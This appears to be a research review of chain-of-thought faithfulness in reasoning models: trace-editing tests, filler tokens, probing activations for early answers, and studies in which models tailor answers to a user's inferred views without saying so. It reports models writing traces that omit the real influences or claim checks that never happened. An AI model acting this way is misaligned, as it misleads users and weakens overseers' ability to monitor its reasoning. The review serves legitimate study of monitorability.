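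In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models whose raw traces were available, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. This information appears in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's views.

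The researchers took the answers that matched the user's views and checked each trace for a stated decision to tailor the answer. Merely mentioning the user's views did not count. On all 15 models, such statements were 8 to 77 percentage points less common when the information came from a tool. They were also less common when the model had to infer the user's views. This matters for agents like the one that traded NVIDIA shares, because they get much of their information through tools.

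Chance may be a simpler explanation for some of the gap. The researchers paired each scenario with two opposing views, so an answer could match the user's view by chance. They left out cases where the model took a firm position without any information about the user, but that does not remove every chance match. If information from tools had less effect on the answers, more of the matches in those cases would be due to chance, and there would be no tailoring for the trace to mention.

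Instructing the models to say where their information came from did not reliably help. How often the traces failed to mention that the model had tailored its answer depended on whether the information came from a tool or the user's message. With the instruction, this gap shrank on seven models and grew on four. On four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the traces failed to mention tailoring more often when the information was in the user's message.

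Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 with the conversation, the answer and the trace. The trace added at most 0.02 to its score, and made no detectable improvement when the information came from a tool.

### Does an explanation have to list every influence?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that researchers often expect too much of a trace. Nobody knows how a model reached its conclusion, so researchers often test an easier question, whether the answer depends on anything besides the text of the trace. But most decisions, by people or models, depend on far more than anyone could write down, so people's explanations leave things out too.

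Zaman and Srivastava, who distinguish an incomplete trace from an unfaithful one, tried to find out how many omissions are due to brevity. They reasoned that if a model left out a hint to keep its trace short, another trace for the same prompt might include it. They generated 128 responses per question from each of three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 responses that followed a hint would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares next to an answer, more responses made little difference. Brevity may therefore explain some omissions, but probably not those of the metadata and black-square hints. Readers normally have only one trace, so they can miss a hint that another trace would have mentioned.

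These experiments test whether the trace mentions one detail that changed the answer. That is a much lower standard than a complete account, which would be unreasonable to demand. In the loan test, religion made no difference to most decisions, so a trace that didn't mention it in those cases left out nothing important. But when religion did change a decision, the bank and the applicant would both need to know.

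In the film example, the traces gave two different release dates for the same film, and each date supported the answer Yes. Writing that the model did not know the release date would have taken fewer words, so brevity cannot explain this example either.

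## Do the written steps produce the answer?

A trace can mention every detail that influenced an answer and still contain steps that the model did not need. Researchers test for this by changing the trace while keeping the question the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four such tests, which later studies still use or respond to.

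### Four ways to edit a trace

In one experiment, researchers told a model that 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. They asked it to choose, from a list of options, the share of all Huhulians who have at least four televisions. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 in its trace and chose 7.2%. The researchers then had another model insert a mistake into the trace, giving the second figure as 20% instead of 24%, and let the first model continue from there. It calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model used the wrong figure from its trace even though the correct one was still in the question.

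The table lists the four edits and the usual interpretation of each result.

| Edit | Result is the same as with the original trace | Result is different |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer | The model did not need the missing steps | The model needed something in the missing steps |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignored the step or corrected it | The answer depends on the step |
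| Reword the trace | The exact wording did not matter | The wording carried information a reader would miss, or the new version lost some content |
| Replace the trace with filler, such as rows of dots | The extra tokens were enough, whatever their content | The content of the trace mattered |

These interpretations can be wrong. If steps are cut from the trace, a model may work them out in its activations, even though it would have used the written steps if they had been there. It may also correct an inserted mistake later in the trace, so the answer stays the same even though it depends on the trace. Edited traces are also unusual inputs, which a model may treat differently from its own text. Even when the answer does depend on the trace, the trace may leave out other influences on the answer.

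### Dependence on the trace varies by task and by model

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces were short, averaging four sentences. In the table, the columns for cuts and mistakes give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Question set | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
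|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
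| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the model's answer with a trace differed from its answer without one more than 60% of the time. On the three science sets, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time, partly because the model could already answer most of those questions.

Answers can depend on a trace that does not improve them. On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than answers in any other task tested except algebra. On HellaSwag, the trace made the answers less accurate.

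Rewording the traces made almost no difference to accuracy, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in the choice of words. Replacing the traces with equally long strings of dots gave no better results than answering straight away, and slightly worse results on some question sets.

Dependence on the trace also tended to fall as models got larger. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion model did. The researchers suspected that the larger model could more often answer without help. On addition problems, dependence was lower for larger models and for easier sums, which supported this explanation. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were an exception on most sets, probably because they could not make good use of a trace.

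The finding compares models on the same questions, and people now give models much harder ones, so it doesn't show that today's much larger models hardly use their traces. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations without writing any steps. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.8% and Qwen3-235B got 11.0%. GPT-5.5 would therefore hardly need written steps for such a problem, whereas Qwen3-235B probably would. How much a model relies on its steps has to do with how hard the problem is for that model, so a result for one model and task doesn't carry over to others.

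Lanham and colleagues also point out that they had no independent record of how the model reached its answers. They could rule out some explanations of how the trace related to the answer, but they could not tell whether they had thought of every possible explanation.

### Which steps matter, and can a reader tell?

Reasoning models now write traces with hundreds of steps, so it is useful to know which of them changed the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this without editing the text. They took a trace up to a certain step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original. Then they did the same with the step included. The importance of the step is the difference:

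importance = P(same answer, given the trace with the step) − P(same answer, given the trace up to the step)

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had shifted this probability by more than 10 percentage points.

In one trace about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which had no effect on the probability. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Both lines express doubt about earlier work, so a reader would have little reason to think that only one of them affected the probability.

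Consequential steps were rare. The main tests used three small Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode off, on mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to competition questions. In one test set, only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and the share was lower with reasoning mode on. Harder problem sets had more responses with at least one consequential step, which fits what Lanham and colleagues found about easy tasks.

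The researchers then gave the traces to other language models and asked them to rate how much each step had mattered. Noise in the measurements made a perfect score impossible, so the researchers estimated the highest achievable score by checking how well half of the reruns predicted the results from the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached one-ninth of that score on problems from five of the sets and one-sixth on problems from another set.

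Training the judges on measured examples helped, mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. On the five sets, the trained judges reached about half the ceiling for those responses, but only 10% to 20% of it for responses that ended in a right answer. Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to spot than good ideas. In wrong responses, the consequential step was also often the one that gave the final answer, which is easy for a judge to guess.

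All the readers in this comparison were language models, so an experienced mathematician might do better. But researchers and developers often use language models to grade reasoning steps, and the result is discouraging for that use.

A score near zero does not mean that the model ignored a step. In the triangle problem from the start, almost every rerun from just before the line "c = 13" would calculate 13 and then answer 30, so adding the line would hardly change the odds of that answer. Yet if a researcher changed the line to "c = 14", the model might well answer 31. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero. Inserting a mistake can therefore show that the model uses a line even when rerunning the trace shows that the line hardly changed the likely answer.

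The same point applies to their finding about stronger models. They measured the share of responses in which the model, from the first step onward, was always more likely than not to reach the right answer. This share rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, and from 24% to 61% when they turned on reasoning mode in the smallest. They conclude that the stronger models had effectively solved more of the problems before they began to write. But the model wrote out new steps in every rerun, so the figures show only that it reached the right answer reliably when it could write.

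A hint in the prompt can result in a trace with no consequential steps. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with reasoning mode on, 100 stories whose writers most readers had judged to be in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time. Only 15% of these responses had a consequential step, compared with 58% without the hint. Some of the steps that didn't affect the answer mentioned the hint, so a trace can include evidence of an influence without affecting the answer itself.

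### Can a right answer come with wrong steps?

People often take a correct answer as a sign that the steps before it were sound. This assumption is hard to check at scale because a program cannot easily verify reasoning in ordinary language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a collection of artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use.

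In one problem, the model must find the number of organs in a salt marsh, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in a marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in a manatee, so 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh, also 21. A manatee therefore has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and a marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The problem also contains a sentence about walruses that the model should ignore.

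Suppose a trace should add the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea, but adds the number of manatees instead. There are 21 salivary glands and 21 manatees, so the arithmetic is correct and the answer is still 14. But the step makes no sense, and the checking program rejects the trace.

The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training.

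| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Invalid traces with no error in form or arithmetic | 19 | 200 | 384 |

On familiar problems, a correct answer almost always came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, almost a third of correct answers came with an invalid one. In about half of those invalid traces, a reader could have found the error only by comparing each step with the problem. The program could not parse most of the others.

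Some of these correct answers were probably luck. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time, because one zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. An invalid trace may also be faithful. If the model did use the number of manatees, the trace records its actual mistake. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they warn against applying their rates to large models. But they do show that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that the steps are valid as problems move beyond what the model saw in training.

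Puduppully and colleagues also question whether a trace without unnecessary steps is a sign of planning, since this pattern came largely from the training examples. The model almost never calculated a quantity it did not need, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence that it worked out in advance what the question required. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that calculated everything, the share of traces for 15-operation problems with no unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40%.

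Dai and Fan found a similar mismatch in much larger models in their counting task. The traces they classified included 80 with correct answers for strings longer than the model could usually count, and 30 of those contained no actual count. One model, whose usual limit was 132 symbols, stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Dai and Fan think that the count was already available in the activations. An exact guess would be surprising, though some lucky guesses are likely among traces selected for their correct answers. For some of the models, the visible text is only a summary and may have left out a count that was in the raw trace.

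Wrong answers often had the same problem. In 434 of 697 cases, the answer did not follow from anything in the visible trace. One model miscounted 37 symbols as 36 and wrote that it had done "multiple checks", none of which appeared in the trace.

In the largest group of wrong answers, however, the written steps probably did lead to the answer. The model wrote out a copy of the string or a numbered list, stopped too early or too late, and reported where the copy or list ended. One list went up to 1,000.

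### Can meaningless tokens do the work?

If a model can reach an answer that its trace doesn't support, it may benefit only from the extra forward passes, whatever the tokens are. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this idea with filler tokens and showed that dots can replace written steps on certain problems.

In one of their tasks, the model gets a list of digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, which ends in 0, and so do the second digits.

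A small model had to decide whether any three of 12 items, each three digits long, added up to a required total. When it answered immediately, its accuracy was 66%, which was close to guessing. With a row of dots before the answer, it reached 100%. A dot means nothing, but the network computes activations at its position, and these can store the sum of one pair of items. The next layer can then check whether a third item completes the sum, and the final position can check whether this happened at any dot. The network can process all the pairs at once because no pair depends on the result for another.

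The model needed special training to use the dots. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained the pair sums written out. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%, no better than when the model answered immediately. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones didn't teach the model to use dots either.

Unlike a written "13", a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations that depend on each other. For this reason, Pfau and colleagues do not expect filler to help with problems such as working out whether two points in a large graph are connected.

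Filler did not help commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 in tests from 2023, but it helps several newer models, even without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports tests of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On short systems of equations, such as finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On adding two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%.

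The researchers could often read the intermediate results from the activations at the dots. When the model got the sum of two facts wrong, these activations usually contained both facts but not their sum, so the model had recalled the numbers and failed to add them. The researchers also copied the activations at the filler positions from one question's run to another's. On the equations, this changed 35% of the answers, and in 6% of cases the model gave the exact answer to the other question. The filler positions therefore held information that the model used.

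Baherwani and colleagues inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer, and found much less consistent gains. The table shows accuracy without and with the numbers for six of their 13 models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
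| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. However, the researchers could not insert the filler into its response themselves, which may have biased the result.

The gains were also small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems, and they did not always come from working on the question. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, other kinds of filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question, so those positions could not have been calculating anything about the problem. The filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

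### Working material or extra computation?

Traces may help for either of two reasons. The model may use their content in later steps, or the extra tokens, whatever they are, may help by letting the network do more computation. Puduppully and colleagues also trained versions of their small model on damaged traces, which helps distinguish these explanations. In some versions, they scrambled the words and numbers at the start of each trace. In another, they paired every problem with a trace from a different problem. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

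| Traces used in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% of sentences scrambled | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From a different problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

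The model trained on traces from other problems also wrote a trace before each answer, but it did no better than the model that wrote none. On these problems, extra tokens did not help unless their content was relevant. The model trained on other problems' traces still solved most problems of up to seven operations, evidently without help from the traces it wrote.

Relevant content did not have to be readable. The model did as well with the first 10% of sentences scrambled as it did with correct traces, although none of its traces passed the checks. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact. A model can therefore depend on its text in a way that a reader cannot follow.

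Brauer and colleagues used the equations to compare dots with written steps. With dots, the intermediate results were spread across the filler positions and appeared in much the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately. With written steps, each result appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down, so the text tracked the computation in this simple case.

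Dai and Fan also have evidence that written information can override information in the activations. When they replaced stored activations in their object-tracking task, the model's immediate answers changed. With reasoning on, the model went back over the written history, and the replacement did not affect the answer in 38 of 39 cases. Reasoning also let 12 of 13 models track more moves, typically more than four times as many.

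The evidence suggests that models use the written steps to reach their answers on long problems where each step needs the result of the one before. When a model can solve a problem in one pass, or work on its parts in parallel, the content of the trace may have little or no effect on the answer. Many real tasks contain both kinds of problem, so an answer could depend on some lines of a trace and not on others.

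The filler experiments replace the whole trace, so they don't show how much hidden computation happens during an ordinary one. The network computes activations at every position in a line such as "c = 13", just as it does at a dot, and could use them for calculations unrelated to the triangle's third side.

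## Has the model settled on its answer before it stops writing?

Researchers can look for hidden computation in an ordinary trace by trying to read the final answer from the model's activations while it is still writing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1. In response to a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Yet a probe of the activations gave option B a probability of over 90% as soon as the model had read the question, and the probability stayed that high while the model compared the options. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it reads like deliberation even though the answer can already be read from the activations.

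### How to read an answer early

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many questions and save the activations together with the answer that the model eventually gave. They adjust the probe's weights until it predicts those answers from the activations, and then test it on new questions. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the activations at a single position. It multiplies them by a table of weights, W, and adds a constant, b, for each possible answer:

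scores = W × activations + b

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

Linear probes did badly on R1's traces. The best one predicted the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 32% of the time, averaged over positions, compared with about 28% for guessing. Boppana and colleagues reached 88% with an attention probe, which combines activations from earlier positions and learns how much weight to give each. They trained it on responses cut off at random points so that it would work at any stage of a response.

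A probe this flexible might compute part of the answer itself, from information the model has not yet combined. To rule this out, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random answers and found that it did no better than chance. But random answers have no pattern that carries over to new questions, so any probe would have scored at chance.

Forced answers are a better check because they need no training. The researchers cut the trace at some point, as Lanham and colleagues did, and add the marker that ends the reasoning and the start of an answer. They then read the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but not whether it would have kept that answer if it had gone on reasoning.

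Boppana and colleagues compared both methods with a model that read only the text. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the trace so far, and asked which option the model that wrote the trace was going to choose. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

### Recall questions and hard science questions

The researchers tested R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, most of which need recall more than reasoning. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

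On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the model's choice well from the start of the trace, and Gemini caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much closer to guessing and improved gradually. The table shows the difference in rate of improvement between Gemini and each of the other methods. A value near zero means that Gemini's predictions from the text improved about as fast as the other method's predictions.

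| Model and questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answer and text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for R1, but for gpt-oss-120b the difference on the hard questions was still about half that on the easy ones. Because the researchers trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux, the probes may have missed some early answers on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answers don't have this problem and show the same contrast. Gemini was told to hold back when in doubt, which probably made the text look less revealing than it was, but that instruction applied to both sets.

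In smaller models trained on R1's output, probes were less accurate at the start of the trace. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models often depended less on their traces on the same questions.

Software can stop a model early if a probe can already read its answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In one comparison, they stopped R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens. In both cases, the probe's answers kept 97% of R1's original accuracy.

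### Written changes of mind

Traces often contain remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". These changes of mind were less common when the probe's confidence in an answer was high throughout, which suggests that they are not only a habit of style. In 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Gemini identified 2.0 changes of mind per 100 steps in those responses, compared with 4.5 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

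Changes of mind are therefore about twice as common when the probe's confidence is lower, and some appear in responses where the probe's output stayed steady. This is weaker than the claim in the study's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's output.

Sometimes the probe's prediction clearly changes along with the text. One question asked what the line `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

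Boppana and colleagues found no general link between individual steps where the model wrote that it was reconsidering and shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to write that it was reconsidering in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. With gpt-oss-120b, the written remark tended to come before the shift. The results also changed a lot when the researchers used a different number of steps. A written change of mind is thus some evidence that the answer was uncertain during that response, but it does not reliably mark when the model's answer changed.

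### The sentence that brings the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science problems, making the model give an answer after every sentence of its trace. They kept only the traces that had made a clear difference to the answer. The model's confidence usually rose in one jump. With gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as big as the next largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces the largest jump the commitment boundary.

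Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. This timing varied more between models than between question sets, so difficulty alone does not explain when answers form. The models sometimes held a different answer with some confidence and dropped it before settling on the final one. Their traces often still read as if they were checking the answer after they had settled on it.

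To test whether the later text affected the answer, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed half of the numbers, 72% of the answers stayed the same if the changes came after the boundary and 27% if they came before.

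The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also cut off the trace at the boundary, so the model had no later text in which to detect the changes. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered 28% of the answers, which suggests that this text had some influence, although wrong numbers can mislead a model even where the right ones had added nothing. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that forcing an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning.

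### How often do the text and the activations agree?

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations step by step in nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They measured commitment with the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. It passes activations from a layer inside the network directly to the final stage, which scores the tokens. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token got a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared in it. A step matched if both or neither had happened.

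Suppose a ten-step trace first states the answer in step 8, but the logit lens detects it from step 2 onwards. Steps 2 to 7 are mismatches, so the trace scores 40%. The average across all models and problem sets was 61.9%. Results ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems to 92% for a small version of R1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 hardly changed the average.

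The other 38% of steps include mismatches in both directions, so they can't all be read as cases where the model had settled on an answer before writing it. On MMLU-Pro, the answer tended to appear in the text first. A trace could count as having reached the right answer just by listing it among other options. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so if a model settles on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, every step counts as a match.

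In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the probability of the answer barely changed from one step to the next. They call these steps "confabulated" and think the model had usually already settled on its answer and was just continuing to write. They have some good evidence for this. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

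Another of their checks is less informative. They found that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but they had selected the steps because the probability was nearly constant. About 85% of the steps also came from responses in which the model did not commit to an answer two or more steps before writing it, so by the study's own measure, most of the steps did not follow an unusually early commitment.

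The match was also lower where traces improved accuracy most, but this result depended on the planning problems. The correlation was −0.42 with them and +0.09 without them. If the negative correlation held more generally, it would be worrying for anyone who relies on traces for difficult tasks.

### Arithmetic worked out during the trace

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found that models had not settled on their answers in advance when solving small arithmetic problems. In a typical problem, the model must find A given A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. It copies the equations into its trace, writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, and finally A = 6.

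The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every position, layer and variable. Each was trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000 new ones. No sum in the test problems appeared in the training problems, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 = 5.

Before Qwen2.5-7B started its trace, the best probes identified the value of B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. During the trace, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both. Each value became readable in the equation where the model wrote it. All nine models tested on this type of problem showed the same order. The models had apparently made some progress on B while reading the question, but not on A, which depends on B.

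Kudo and colleagues then replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's activations with activations from a different problem. Replacing activations in the trace could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. The model evidently worked from the equations it had copied into the trace.

The set-up made this outcome more likely, because each prompt contained three worked examples in exactly this format and the models solved nearly all the problems. A linear probe can also miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form. But *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other multi-step tasks. In one that depends on counting digits, the exact answer became readable only after the model had counted them all. On tasks that depend more on understanding meaning, a rough signal sometimes appeared early, but it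 was less accurate than the model's answers when it was asked to respond without a trace.

### A readable answer may not be a settled one

A probe that finds an answer in a model's activations may have found only what the model is about to write. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum value of an expression. It did the decisive reasoning in step 2, where it wrote out the inequality that gives the answer, 16, but the logit lens gave that answer a probability of zero. The probability was 1 only in step 3, when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16.

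In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined moments when the next name in a reasoning trace differs from the final answer. Their puzzles have several named candidates, only one of which is right. They took the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in traces that had not yet named the right one. At that token, a probe trained to predict the next name was correct 96.6% of the time, while a probe trained to predict the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In the conclusion of the trace, the final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer, but it was correct 86% of the time one token before.

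This probably does not account for the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, with an attention probe like the one used on R1. At positions where the next option in the text differed from the final answer, probe accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above it for the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline. The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some probes did not train properly. Researchers who report an early answer therefore need to check each time that their probe is not just detecting the next few words.

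Even if the answer is present before the trace begins, the text can still change it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the trace in five small models that had no reasoning training. The table gives the results for one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, on four tasks, each with two possible answers. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

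| Task | Probe score | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where the trace helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that models often determine their answer before they write. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which supports this conclusion in most cases.

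But when the researchers replaced the trace with a misleading one, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, even though the probes were almost perfect on this task. On the sports sentences, the ellipsis alone changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers, although a probe could predict them well. An early answer of this kind is a first guess that can still change.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

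To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes as expected. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this with the carries in addition. In 47 + 38, for example, 7 + 8 makes 15, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Probes could read such carries from the activations of two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. If the model uses that information, changing the carry from 1 to 0 should change its answer from 85 to 75.

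Dalton tried three kinds of intervention, and none worked reliably. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe had found did not control the carry. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap between two problems produced the expected answer in 1.6% of 64 cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the eight tokens before the calculation never produced the expected answer. The probes had not shown that the model uses the carry information, and the failed interventions do not prove that it doesn't, because the model may store carries in a more complicated form or the interventions may have been in the wrong place.

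Cox and colleagues had more success. They pushed the activations towards "yes" or "no" at every token after the prompt, along the direction their probe had found. In one example, the model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. With a push towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. These pushes changed more answers than equally strong pushes in random directions, so the probe's direction does affect the answer. However, the researchers were still pushing when the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed that token directly. The method had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

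Li and colleagues reduced the component of the activations that corresponds to the answer's token. In the most striking case, this switched 55% of the answers between right and wrong, but that figure is based on 20 problems and on whichever of four intervention strengths had the largest effect on the answer's probability. Three of the strengths reversed the component rather than just removing it. Some of the outputs then became repeated fragments of the answer word. This shows that the model needs the component to write the word, but it is weaker evidence that the model had used it to decide on the answer.

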